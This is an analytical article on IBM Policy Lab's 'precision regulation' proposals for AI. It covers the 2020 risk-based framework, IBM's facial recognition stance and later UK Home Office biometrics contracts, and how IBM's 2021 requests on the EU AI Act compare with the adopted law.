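# IBM Policy Lab and its "precision regulation" agenda for AI

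## IBM Policy Lab and its 2020 framework for AI rules

IBM Policy Lab is the public policy unit of the technology company IBM. It publishes position papers for lawmakers and officials, mainly in Washington and Brussels, on artificial intelligence (AI), cloud security, digital skills, the reporting of cyberattacks and other subjects. Its central proposal for AI is "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules that target specific uses and users of a technology and impose greater duties where the risk of harm is higher. Such a law would regulate software that ranks job applicants, for example, but not the statistical methods the software uses.

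The lab started work in November 2019, according to VentureBeat, and IBM formally launched it in January 2020 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Ginni Rometty, then chief executive, hosted a panel on trust and innovation. The day before the panel, the lab's two directors, Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, released the framework in IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). By then the European Commission had signalled that it would legislate on AI, and the White House had just issued guidelines that stressed avoiding burdensome controls. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had also called for regulation the day before the paper's release.

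### The people and the money

Hagemann, who ran the lab from Washington, came from think tanks, where he had written on "soft law", meaning standards and guidance that steer companies without the force of law. Leclerc, in Brussels, had joined IBM in 2015 from the trade association Digitaleurope. He led the company's EU affairs team and held committee posts at two business lobby groups. The framework relies heavily on standards bodies, which reflects both backgrounds.

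The IBM Policy Lab is part of IBM's Government and Regulatory Affairs department, which does the company's lobbying and must approve all of it in advance, though VentureBeat called the lab a think tank. Christopher Padilla, then the vice president in charge of the department, spoke for the lab at its launch. He saw "an abundance of technology but a shortage of actionable policy ideas", according to the announcement, which MC Press Online published as *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*. IBM gives no money to parties or candidates and has no political action committee, according to its *Contributions and expenditures*, so it relies more on policy papers and meetings with officials.

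Mike Harney now holds Padilla's title. Before joining IBM, he handled public affairs for CLEAR, a biometric identity company, and from 2021 to 2023 he was chief of staff at the US Department of Commerce, according to The Conference Board's *Mike Harney*.

It is harder to establish whether the lab still publishes under its own name. An undated IBM page lists Hagemann and Leclerc as co-directors. IBM's policy home page offers a newsletter by the pair, but it also quotes Padilla as head of the department, which makes it a poor guide to the lab's current status. In May 2024 IBM posted advice there on complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Later mentions of the two men come from their other work for the company. Chanthadavong's *IBM pushes for EU to make AI open and collaborative* reports that Leclerc spoke as IBM's EU Affairs Director when the company presented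 a digital agenda to the EU's new leadership. BBB National Programs' *Ryan Hagemann*, a speaker's biography for a 2024 event, lists him as both global AI policy lead and co-director of the lab. Harney's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a federal disclosure form signed in April, lists him as one of three people lobbying on technology policy. None of these sources names a new director or suggests that IBM has closed the lab.

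IBM's spending on federal lobbying has fallen. Kadoa, a data company, puts it at $5.2 million for 2024, $3.6 million for 2025 and $1.8 million for the first nine months of 2026. The 2025 figure is plausible given that Quiver Quantitative, another data service, reported $1.04 million for the first quarter of that year and $1.22 million for the second. These totals cover everything IBM lobbies on, including tax, trade, patents and quantum computing, so the amount spent on AI can't be determined from them. Early in 2025 IBM listed AI bias, foundation models and open-source AI among its lobbying subjects, whereas its April 2026 form has only the words "Artificial Intelligence" and a mention of the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

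IBM reported spending €1.75 million to €2 million on lobbying in Brussels in its most recent filing with the EU's Transparency Register, but did not state the year. LobbyFacts' *IBM Corporation (IBM)* lists the same range for 2020, along with the equivalent of 6.75 full-time lobbyists and 124 meetings with the European Commission. Either the spending has hardly changed since then or IBM has not updated its page.

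### What came before the framework

IBM published its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018. The principles are that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and the insights drawn from it belong to their creator, and that new technology must be transparent and explainable. An internal AI Ethics Board reviews how IBM applies such commitments to its own products and services. The Org's *Christina Montgomery* lists Montgomery, a former chair of that board, as later becoming vice president of Government and Regulatory Affairs, so she has held senior posts in both ethics and lobbying.

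Before its 2020 AI framework, IBM used the phrase "precision regulation" in a 2019 proposal on illegal online content. The proposal concerned Section 230, the American law that shields internet platforms from most liability for what their users post. IBM wanted platforms to keep this protection only if they took "reasonable care" to prevent unlawful uses of their services. It then published a paper on facial recognition in November 2019. In both cases IBM sought a middle course between leaving a technology alone and restricting it wholesale, and the 2020 framework extends that approach to AI in general.

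IBM also signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-sponsored pledge, in February 2020. It has a joint Tech Ethics Lab with the University of Notre Dame, and the lab's associate director helped build IBM's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, according to the World Economic Forum's *Heather Domin*.

### How the framework works

Hagemann and Leclerc begin with three pillars. Accountability should match the risk of the application and the company's role in it. Transparency should cover where AI is used, how it works there and why it reaches its results. Fairness and security should come from testing for bias before release and during use, especially where a system makes decisions automatically or the stakes are high.

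The framework assigns obligations to companies according to whether they are providers or owners. A provider contributes research, tools or programming interfaces (which let one program use another) for building AI systems. An owner trains, controls, operates or owns an AI model in commercial use. One company can be both. The framework makes this distinction because responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to prevent a given harm.

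The EU AI Act later gave one of IBM's terms, "provider", a different meaning. Under the Act, a provider is the party that places a system on the market, and it carries most of the legal duties. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. If a software house trains a hiring model and sells it to an employer who runs it, both are owners in IBM's scheme, but under the Act the software house is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

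The next step is a two-stage risk assessment. Every provider and owner first makes a high-level estimate of the harm a system could do, considering its intended use, its end user, its degree of automation and whether the end user relies substantially on the output. If the risk looks high, the company must carry out a detailed assessment, document it, keep it for a minimum period and make it auditable. A cursory appraisal is usually enough for a low-risk system. Hagemann and Leclerc do not list high-risk uses, provide a scoring method or specify the minimum period, and they leave the first judgement to the company that wants to sell or use the system.

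Five "policy imperatives" then apply, with a strictness that varies with the risk.

1. Providers and owners appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal guidance and for compliance bodies such as an ethics board.
2. They apply different rules to different risks, by way of the assessment just described.
3. They disclose the purpose of an AI system to consumers and businesses, though not its source code or trade secrets. Benign uses may need no disclosure.
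4. They make sure that a system with potentially significant effects on individuals can explain how and why it reached a conclusion. This requires an audit trail for input and training data. Owners and operators also supply documentation that the end user can understand, with such things as confidence measures and error analysis.
5. They test for bias, fairness, robustness and security, before sale or deployment and afterwards, and they fix what they find.

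IBM's own model for the third and fourth imperatives was the AI FactSheet, which its researchers proposed in 2018. They borrowed the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that a product meets a given standard. A FactSheet records what an AI service is for, how well it performs, where its data came from and what its developers did about safety and security. Buyers can use FactSheets to compare services without seeing their code. But the supplier writes the FactSheet, so its value depends on whether anyone checks it.

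Most of the five duties apply to both providers and owners. The paper gives only owners the extra work of providing documentation for end users, complying with discrimination, privacy and employment law, and monitoring the system after release. No duty falls on providers alone. IBM sells tools and cloud services to other businesses, so it is the provider in many of its contracts, and its customers would do the extra work in those cases. Owners' control over how a system is used partly justifies this, since an employer knows how it uses a hiring tool and the maker of a programming interface may not. But a customer can rarely inspect the component it has bought, and the paper does not require the provider to supply what the customer would need to run its own tests.

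Hagemann and Leclerc ask governments to do three things. The first is to designate or recognise bodies that bring industry and others together to write AI standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States or CENELEC, a European standards organisation. The second is to help fund testbeds, where researchers, companies and affected communities can try out AI systems under controlled conditions. The third is to reward companies that voluntarily adopt recognised standards, possibly with a safe harbor that would protect companies meeting those standards from some legal liability. Hagemann and Leclerc do not specify which kinds of liability it would cover.

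The procedure depends on knowing what a system will be used for. This makes it hard to apply to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, because the developer may release it before anyone has decided how to use it. The 2020 paper does not address this case. IBM's later opposition to licensing such models reflects the same preference for regulating uses.

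### Two systems run through the assessment

In a hypothetical example that is not IBM's, one company uses software to rank job applicants and reject the lowest-ranked before a recruiter sees them. Another uses software to plan the order of a van's parcel deliveries.

| | Hiring screen | Parcel routing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and harm | Controls who gets an interview; bias can shut people out of work | Orders the stops on a round; an error makes parcels late |
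| Automation | High: it rejects people without review | High: routes go straight to the driver |
| Reliance of the end user | Heavy: the recruiter sees only those who pass | Heavy: the driver follows the route |
| Likely rating | High risk | Low risk |
| Ethics official | Required | Required |
| Assessment | Detailed, documented, auditable, kept on file | Cursory appraisal |
| Disclosure | Tell applicants that AI ranks them, and for what purpose | Probably none |
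| Explanation | Reasons for a rejection, data audit trail, error analysis | None, if no individual is significantly affected |
| Testing | Bias, robustness and security, before and during use; compliance with employment law | Basic checks, mostly of robustness and security |

The two systems are alike in automation and reliance and differ only in possible harm, so in practice harm has to count most, although the paper assigns no weights. Because the framework rates uses, a system's rating can also change when its software doesn't. If the delivery company began to use the routing data to set drivers' pay or dismiss slow drivers, the system would affect individuals much as the hiring screen does. The company would have to keep watching for such changes and reassess the system when they occur.

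### The survey

IBM released the paper with a survey it had sponsored from the polling company Morning Consult. The survey found that 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred a "precision regulation" approach to technology, while fewer than 10% in either region supported broad regulation. The remainder, more than a quarter of Americans and more than a fifth of Europeans, gave some other answer or none. Both the paper and the announcement in MC Press Online omit the sample size, the European countries covered and the wording of the question. These omissions matter a good deal because IBM coined the phrase and few respondents can have heard it before. "Precision" is a flattering word, so the result could reflect the label as much as the policy.

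The less quoted results are more useful because they concern recognisable measures. Sixty per cent of Americans and seventy per cent of Europeans supported AI regulation. Two-thirds of Americans and nearly three-quarters of Europeans favoured rules such as risk assessments, bias testing before deployment and notice that AI is playing a part in a decision. IBM reported that only "strong pluralities", a term that usually means less than half, favoured compulsory disclosure for companies that create or distribute AI.

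### Is it light-touch regulation?

Critics of industry proposals often suspect that a company asks for regulation in order to get less of it, and in this case they had some grounds. Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, described the aim as rules stricter than industry might write alone but milder than governments might impose. Padilla told them openly that if companies refused to engage or simply waited, governments would eventually react to some incident with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". He added that complying with standards could become a selling point and might lower a company's legal liability.

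In the framework, Hagemann and Leclerc write that "it's past time to move from principles to policy", and several of their proposed duties would be demanding if a legislature enacted them. Auditable assessments and continued bias testing cost money, and few companies did either routinely in 2020. But on bias testing, arguably the most important of the five duties, they hold that governments can encourage good practice through agreed definitions, best practices and global standards, without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Their own survey had just found large majorities for regulation that includes bias testing. Hagemann and Leclerc name no regulator or penalty, and they propose no ban on any use beyond what discrimination law already forbids.

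IBM's announcement was more definite about audits than the paper itself. For higher-risk uses, it proposed "co-regulation", a modest audit regime in which companies do the testing and government makes spot checks. In 2021 the Policy Lab went further and asked lawmakers to require assessments and bias testing for high-risk systems.

AI is used in so many industries that a uniform rule would either burden parcel-routing software with the paperwork required of hiring software or set the standard for both so low that job applicants gained little from it. Duties scaled to risk, as IBM proposes, focus companies and officials on the uses that can hurt people. They also let legislators amend existing laws on employment, credit or safety one at a time, which is quicker than building a new legal framework for AI. This is a good argument for proportionate duties but a much weaker one for voluntary standards,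 since a strict, binding rule can also be proportionate. The paper tends to conflate the two. Its safe harbor could also make it harder for an applicant wrongly rejected by a certified system to win compensation than for one wrongly rejected by an uncertified system.

IBM's interests are also more mixed than the criticism of its framework as light-touch suggests. IBM already had an ethics board, so one of its main recommendations would have cost it little and its less prepared rivals more. In January 2020 its sales had shrunk for five consecutive quarters, Brody and Carville noted, and leading the debate on AI rules offered a way to regain public attention. Today it sells watsonx.governance, software that helps companies track their AI systems, risks and compliance duties. Ashoori and Byrd (2026), in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, promise customers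 further tools to monitor new regulation and automate risk and compliance work. A seller of such products benefits when the law requires assessments and records. IBM would probably benefit most from rules that require extensive documentation but limit liability, and the 2020 framework comes fairly close to that.

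## Facial recognition and the choice between banning and restricting

IBM applied precision regulation to facial recognition in November 2019, two months before it published the general framework. According to Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans*, IBM was one of several large companies selling the technology, and opponents had spent a year winning bans and proposing restrictions in places such as San Francisco and Massachusetts. Microsoft, Amazon and the US Chamber of Commerce were also calling for federal rules. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, explained the reason to Axios: "Absent the trust, you're going to see calls for bans."

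Montgomery and Hagemann set out the company's position in IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*. They divide the technology into three categories:

- Face detection establishes that an image contains a face, but not whose it is. A stadium could use it to estimate the size of a crowd.
- Facial authentication relies on one-to-one matching, which compares a face with a single stored profile, as when someone unlocks a phone.
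- Facial matching relies on one-to-many matching, which compares a face with a database of images to find out who the person is. Police use it to look for suspects and missing children.

There are good technical reasons to treat one-to-one and one-to-many matching separately. One-to-one matching makes a single comparison, usually with the person's knowledge, while one-to-many matching may happen without it and makes more comparisons as the database grows. Britain's Police National Database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. If a program wrongly matched one in every million pairs of strangers, it would hardly ever unlock a phone for the wrong person, but a single search of that database would return about 16 wrong people.

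Software that guesses a person's age, gender or mood fits none of the three categories. Montgomery and Hagemann mention it only later, when they discuss advertising signs in shops.

### The argument against blanket bans

Montgomery and Hagemann argue that banning facial recognition entirely would sacrifice useful applications along with dangerous ones. Their examples of useful applications are face scans for travellers who choose to board a plane that way and tools that help rescuers identify the victims of a natural disaster. They see no sense in treating facial recognition on a smartphone and on a police body camera alike.

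This is a good argument against banning all facial recognition. But the city bans that Montgomery and Hagemann criticise applied to government use and did not affect the public's phones. A ban on police use of one-to-many matching would target one use and one user, so it could count as precision regulation. The disagreement is about which uses to forbid. Montgomery and Hagemann name mass surveillance and racial profiling, and IBM later extended this approach to AI in general when it supported the EU's list of prohibited practices. They also hold suppliers accountable for providing facial matching to regimes known for human rights violations. But they do not define mass surveillance, and none of their specific proposals would outlaw it within the United States.

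Those proposals cover consent, exports and policing. An organisation would generally need a person's consent before using facial recognition to authenticate their identity. Social media platforms would need express opt-in consent before scanning uploaded photos for a user's face. A shop using signs that detect customers' age or expression would only have to give clear notice, so that people could leave. The organisation deploying the system would be responsible for getting consent, much as the 2020 framework gives the extra work to owners.

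The paper recommends that the US government control exports of facial recognition, especially one-to-many products, by adding it to the Commerce Control List. The list covers goods with both civilian and military uses that companies may need a licence to sell abroad, and it already included fingerprint and voiceprint scanners.

Montgomery and Hagemann propose that the Justice Department or state attorneys general require police to publish regular reports on their use of the technology. They also propose human checks at appropriate points in an investigation. They do not ask for a warrant, a minimum level of accuracy or a limit on the crimes that would justify a search. These duties are fairly light for police matching, the use that most worried IBM's critics.

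### The case for a ban

Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California branch told Axios that IBM's plan would "clear the way for the deployment of this authoritarian technology in our communities". On this view, rules for police use mainly serve to permit it. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, later went further. He holds that no application of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, as Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. If he is right, no amount of reporting or human checking could make police use of it acceptable.

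Another argument concerns errors, and some of the evidence came from tests of IBM's own software. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that it misidentified the gender of almost 35% of darker-skinned women, against less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, but the results showed how unevenly a commercial product could perform. This argument weakens as software improves. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm from the French company Idemia and found settings that combined high accuracy with no significant demographic variation, according to the Home Office (interior ministry) report *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025).

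Without a temporary ban, police can also adopt the technology before specific rules exist, as happened in Britain. Montgomery and Hagemann praised the UK Information Commissioner in 2019 for seeking a binding code of practice on live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people as they pass. The government did not promise a legal code until November 2026, along with a specific law and a watchdog that could seek to stop police forces from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Existing law, which the Home Office calls a "patchwork", applied in the meantime. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached privacy rights and equality law. The force paused its use of the technology but later resumed it. POST notes that by March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were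 using live facial recognition.

A ban would also have prevented a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, which the Home Office credits with 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. IBM's case against bans rests on benefits like these, which are harder to dismiss than the convenience of faster boarding.

### Krishna's letter to Congress

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, IBM appeared to move much closer to its critics. Arvind Krishna, who had succeeded Rometty as chief executive, wrote to five Democrats in Congress, including Senators Cory Booker and Kamala Harris. The letter covered police reform, job skills and technology, and included three statements on facial recognition.

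1. "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software."
2. IBM opposes and will not condone the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights or purposes at odds with its values and its 2018 Principles.
3. It is time for a "national dialogue on whether and how" domestic police should use facial recognition, in the wording given by ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

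The word "whether" was new. The 2019 paper had taken police use for granted and asked only about its conditions.

Krishna did not say what "general purpose" meant. The first statement covers only IBM's own software, so it leaves open whether IBM would build a custom system for one customer or install another company's face-matching software as part of a larger project. The second opposes certain abuses but does not rule out selling to police forces or immigration services. He also did not say in the letter how much the business earned or what would happen to customers already using the software, so outsiders could not easily judge how much IBM was giving up.

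The coverage left out most of these qualifications. Fortune (2020) wrote that IBM had "pulled out of the facial recognition game" and called this the boldest step yet by a big technology company. The Verge ran an even broader headline, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020). IBM was partly responsible for this, because it told Peters that it would also stop developing and researching "the technology". In context, that could have meant only the general-purpose software, but few readers would have taken it that way.

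Amazon and Microsoft announced pauses within days. Amazon barred police from using the face comparison feature of its Rekognition software in criminal investigations, at first for a year and then indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governed its use. Wilding found that both pauses were still in force in 2023. Both companies kept their products but refused a type of customer, whereas IBM withdrew a product without excluding any type of customer. IBM's step looked more drastic in 2020, but outsiders can more easily check whether Amazon and Microsoft have kept their word, because it is usually clear whether a buyer is a police department.

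In Congress, IBM then turned to police reform more generally. In a letter supporting the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, Padilla (2021) recalled Krishna's call for "responsible use of technology", but none of his four reasons for backing the bill concerned facial recognition.

### Export controls

The US Commerce Department gave IBM an early chance to turn its position into law. In July 2020 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, asked for comments on goods it restricts to protect human rights abroad. It named facial recognition software as a candidate for new licence requirements, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Seeks Public Input on Export Controls for Advanced Surveillance Systems* (2020).

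IBM replied on 11 September, asking for export controls on one-to-many systems, which it called "the type of facial recognition technology most likely to be used for mass surveillance", according to DT Next's *IBM calls for limiting export of facial recognition software*. The controls would cover the high-resolution cameras that collect images and the software that matches them. IBM also wanted to limit the large-scale computing equipment that certain foreign governments could buy for such systems, according to Reuters' *IBM says U.S. should adopt new export controls on facial recognition systems*. The controls would not apply to phone unlocking or airport boarding.

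IBM suggested regrouping countries by their human rights records to decide which governments to restrict. According to Digital Watch's *IBM advocates for US to limit facial recognition exports*, the company also wanted other exporting countries to adopt the same limits, for instance through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Without such an agreement, a government that was denied American software could buy similar software from another country.

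This was precision regulation at its most concrete, because it named a technology and a use and set a test for the buyer. It also posed fairly little risk to IBM's business, since the company had just withdrawn its general-purpose facial recognition product, although limits on computing equipment could have affected its server sales.

The Department responded four years later, in July 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed two new controls on facial recognition, one for systems and one for software. Exporters would have needed a licence for most countries, according to the National Law Review, but the proposal exempted products used solely to detect people or objects or to let individuals into their own devices or facilities. The proposal was close to IBM's three categories, controlling matching but not detection or authentication, but unlike IBM's plan it was unilateral.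 In joint comments published by Human Rights Watch (2024), rights groups welcomed the proposed rules and asked for a further control on "remote biometric identification".

There is no sign that the Department ever adopted the controls. *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the Department's regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists as withdrawn a proposed rule to add and remove items controlled for crime-control reasons. The summary does not mention facial recognition, but the rule's description fits the subject of the 2020 inquiry, so the effort has probably lapsed.

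### The British contracts

In 2009, long before Krishna's letter, IBM won a $390 million contract to supply the British government with a database of faces and fingerprints for passports and identity cards, according to *IBM, CSC Snag British Biometric Passport Contracts* (Mark, 2009).

In 2020 the Home Office gave IBM a contract worth about £7 million to work on the National Law Enforcement Data Service. The service was meant to give police a single point of access to several databases, including the Police National Database and driver records, according to Biometric Update. Privacy International, a campaign group, warned of inaccurate data and heavier policing of migrants and ethnic minorities. The Open Rights Group was more hopeful and thought the service could make police more accountable for how they manage information. The contract is only indirectly relevant to the letter, because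 linking databases that contain photographs is different from supplying software to match the photographs.

The June 2023 contract, for the Home Office Biometrics Matcher Platform, is much more directly relevant. The platform receives a fingerprint or face, passes it to matching software and returns the result. According to ID Tech, Fujitsu had held an earlier contract for the matching technology. The Home Office's award notice (2023) divides the work into five stages. The first two concern police fingerprint searches. The third moves the immigration service's fingerprints and faces to the platform, a step the notice describes as an "enabler" for police face matching. The fourth adds other collections, including passport photographs. The notice's full description of the fifth is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case."

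The Home Office first published the value as £65.7 million, which included tax, and then corrected it to £54.7 million. That sum covers all eight possible years, and the initial term ends in June 2028. IBM can't have been surprised by the fifth stage, because the Home Office's original tender, *Biometrics Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2022), lists the same five stages.

When Wilding reported the contract, Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of being "willing to step over the body and memory of George Floyd" to win it. Mahmoudi said IBM should stop selling one-to-many systems and honour its earlier statements, above all in policing and immigration. An IBM spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict and said IBM still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition. He said the platform helps officials identify suspects from fingerprints and photographs but is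 "not capable of video ingest", which is normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

Mufti's point about video is fair but limited. A system that cannot take in video cannot scan everyone who walks down a street, but police can take a still from a recording and search for the person in it. The Home Office says such searches typically start with images from security cameras, phones, doorbells or social media. Its guidance on immigration and passport searches (Home Office, 2026) expressly allows officials to submit video frames from a security camera. If the fourth stage goes ahead, the platform will also hold photographs of millions of people who are included only because they applied for a passport.

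Searches of stills can also be biased. Police ran more than half a million face searches on the Police National Database between 2018 and 2024, and Home Office tests of its updated algorithm found more false matches for women than for men, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. IBM is not known to have supplied that algorithm, but the finding concerns the same kind of search as the fifth stage.

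IBM's progress on the platform is unclear. In August 2026 the Home Office guidance still described immigration face searches as running on the old system, whose algorithms the third stage was supposed to replace. That suggests a delay, though officials may simply have kept the old name. The police part is proceeding separately as Strategic Facial Matching. The Home Office has chosen Idemia's algorithm for it, and the policing minister said in March 2026 that police would test the new service "in the coming months", according to Jones (2026), in *Police*. In November the department said forces could start using a new algorithm for searches of recorded images in 2027. None of these announcements mentions IBM, so it is uncertain whether the police service will run on its platform.

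IBM has won at least one related contract since. In April 2024 the Home Office (2024) agreed to pay the company £6.0 million over two years to maintain IBM software that "continues to be used" in the department's biometric systems. The notice describes processing and security software and does not mention face matching.

### What IBM promised and what people heard

The 2023 contract is easy to reconcile with the 2019 paper. The contract's fifth stage is one-to-many matching by police, which Montgomery and Hagemann had defended as a way to find suspects and missing children. They also wanted human checks, and in Britain trained operators review the software's possible matches before an investigator acts on them.

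The contract probably complies with the wording of Krishna's letter too. IBM is building the platform for one customer, and the platform connects to separate matching software. If the face algorithm is Idemia's, IBM is not offering "general purpose IBM facial recognition" in any ordinary sense. It is harder to tell whether the contract is consistent with IBM's opposition to mass surveillance, because that depends on whether the term covers only live scanning or also searches of photographs of people not suspected of anything. IBM has taken the narrower reading, which permits the contract.

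The September 2020 comments are more awkward for the company. In them, IBM singled out one-to-many matching as the type of system most likely to be abused, though it did not say that democratic governments should go without it, and the export controls it wanted were aimed at governments with poor human rights records. IBM's own framework also requires a detailed assessment and continued testing for bias for high-risk systems. Mufti's published reply mentions neither the assessment nor the testing and relies instead on what the platform cannot do.

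The public had heard a simpler promise, that IBM was leaving facial recognition on principle. By that standard the contract was a reversal, and it is hard to blame the misunderstanding entirely on journalists, because IBM had told The Verge it was ending development and research. IBM could have prevented most of the dispute by defining "general purpose" in 2020. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* points out that IBM used the phrase in its policy papers without defining it, and that a definition offered after the contract would look like changing the standard after the fact.

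## The EU AI Act and the question of who must comply

In the EU, IBM had to respond to a draft written by the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act in 2021. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It permits high-risk systems, but companies must test and document them and keep them under human oversight. Chatbots and some other systems are subject only to disclosure duties, and most software is subject to almost no duties. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Most duties fall on what the EU calls the provider, the company that places the system on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer. Foundation models, which the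 Act calls general-purpose AI models, have separate rules that depend on what the models can do, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) outlined a risk-based approach a month after IBM released its own framework. In its 2021 submission on the draft Act, IBM praised the draft's continuity with the white paper and noted that it had supported rating systems as high-risk by the severity and probability of serious harm. IBM had also contributed to the Commission's expert group on AI. According to IBM, the Commission followed the group's recommendations in drafting the requirements for high-risk systems. IBM therefore largely supported the draft.

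### What IBM asked for in 2021

In its submission, IBM endorses the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also endorses the draft's bans, citing Krishna's 2020 letter on facial recognition. Most of the rest consists of requests for changes, and the two most important concern how the law would apply to IBM.

IBM wanted the definition of an AI system to exclude general-purpose AI tools, by which it meant software that has no specific end use and serves as a building block for many AI systems. Its example was Watson Studio, where customers build and manage their own models. The company also feared that the draft's long list of techniques would cover ordinary software such as a GPS system. It proposed limiting the definition to software whose outputs the developer cannot fully predict.

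It also asked for a new clause stating that suppliers of software tools, components, pre-trained models and data are not providers in the EU sense. IBM had a commercial reason for this request. It wrote in the submission that "many of our products are general-purpose tools and APIs", which customers train with their own data in many industries. If the law had treated IBM as the provider of whatever those customers built, the company would have had to manage the risks of systems whose purpose it had not chosen and might not know. Under IBM's clause, the customers would manage those risks.

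The draft already took a similar approach, as IBM acknowledged. Its Article 28 made a company responsible if it turned a general tool into a high-risk system, and Recital 60 called for the tool's supplier to cooperate. But a recital explains a law without imposing duties of its own. IBM proposed to put the suppliers' exemption in a binding article and leave their cooperation in the recital. Its customers would then have had clear duties but only a weak claim to IBM's help in meeting them.

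The other requests were narrower:

- **Employment.** IBM objected to treating all employment software as high-risk and wanted the law to distinguish between uses. It did not say which uses it would leave out. It also overstated the problem somewhat, because the draft's list covered recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and the monitoring of workers, but not payroll, for example.
- **Data.** The draft required training data to be free of errors, which IBM called impossible. It suggested data "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry standards".
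- **Source code.** IBM wanted to delete regulators' power to request it, arguing that disclosure would endanger trade secrets and that inspectors did not need the code.
- **Standards.** The Commission would have to request a harmonised standard, meaning one that European standards bodies write to support EU law, before it could issue specifications of its own. It could then step in only if the resulting standard proved inadequate.
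- **Time.** IBM thought that 24 months would be too short to write the standards and to train staff at notified bodies, the organisations that certify products under EU law. It pointed to the timelines of the EU's medical device rules.

### What the law says now

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table compares IBM's requests with the law before and after that change.

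| IBM's request in 2021 | The Act as adopted in 2024 | The 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude general-purpose AI tools from the definition of an AI system | No express exclusion, but a system must infer how to generate its outputs (Article 3(1)) | No change |
| State that suppliers are not providers (EU sense) | Partly met: a company that gives a system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider (EU sense), but developers of general-purpose AI models are providers (EU sense) of those models (Articles 3(3) and 25, Chapter V) | More detailed duties to help customers, with fines |
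| Stop treating every employment use as high-risk | Partly met: a listed use can escape if it poses no significant risk (Article 6(3)) | Simpler registration for systems that escape |
| Accept data vetted to industry standards | Partly met: data must be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible" (Article 10(3)) | No change |
| Remove access to source code | Refused, but access is a last resort (Article 74(13)) | The EU's AI Office gains the same power over some systems |
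| Put harmonised standards first | Largely met, though late standards also let the Commission step in (Article 41) | No change |
| Allow more than 24 months | Refused for listed uses; 36 months for regulated products (Article 113) | About 40 and 48 months |

A match between IBM's requests and the final law does not prove that IBM influenced it. Many other companies and organisations commented on the same draft, and some provisions have a more obvious origin. The final definition of an AI system closely follows one agreed at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rule that a new high-risk purpose brings new responsibility was already in the Commission's own draft. No large data set is free of errors, so lawmakers could have seen without IBM's help that requiring error-free data was unworkable.

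The employment rule resembles IBM's general method more than its specific request. Article 6(3) lets a company exempt a system in any area on the high-risk list if, for instance, the system performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The company makes that judgement itself, documents it and shows it to the authorities on request, much as IBM's 2020 framework left the first estimate of risk to the company. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so software that ranks job applicants would almost certainly remain high-risk.

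IBM lost the argument over source code but gained some protection. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, an authority can see the code only if it needs it to judge whether a high-risk system complies and if tests and audits based on the company's data and documents have not settled the matter. Inspectors may therefore rarely ask for it. They have full access to the data used to train and test the system, which can reveal as much about bias as the code does. IBM did not contest that power in its submission.

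IBM had also complained that companies might face a separate authority in each member state with no single point of contact. The Act now requires each state to designate such a contact. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, a Commission body, sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If IBM built a hiring assistant on an IBM model, the AI Office would supervise it and could demand the assistant's source code on the same two conditions.

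### General-purpose models and the division of duties

The 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added one during negotiations that ended in a political deal in December 2023. Chapter V requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the models the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

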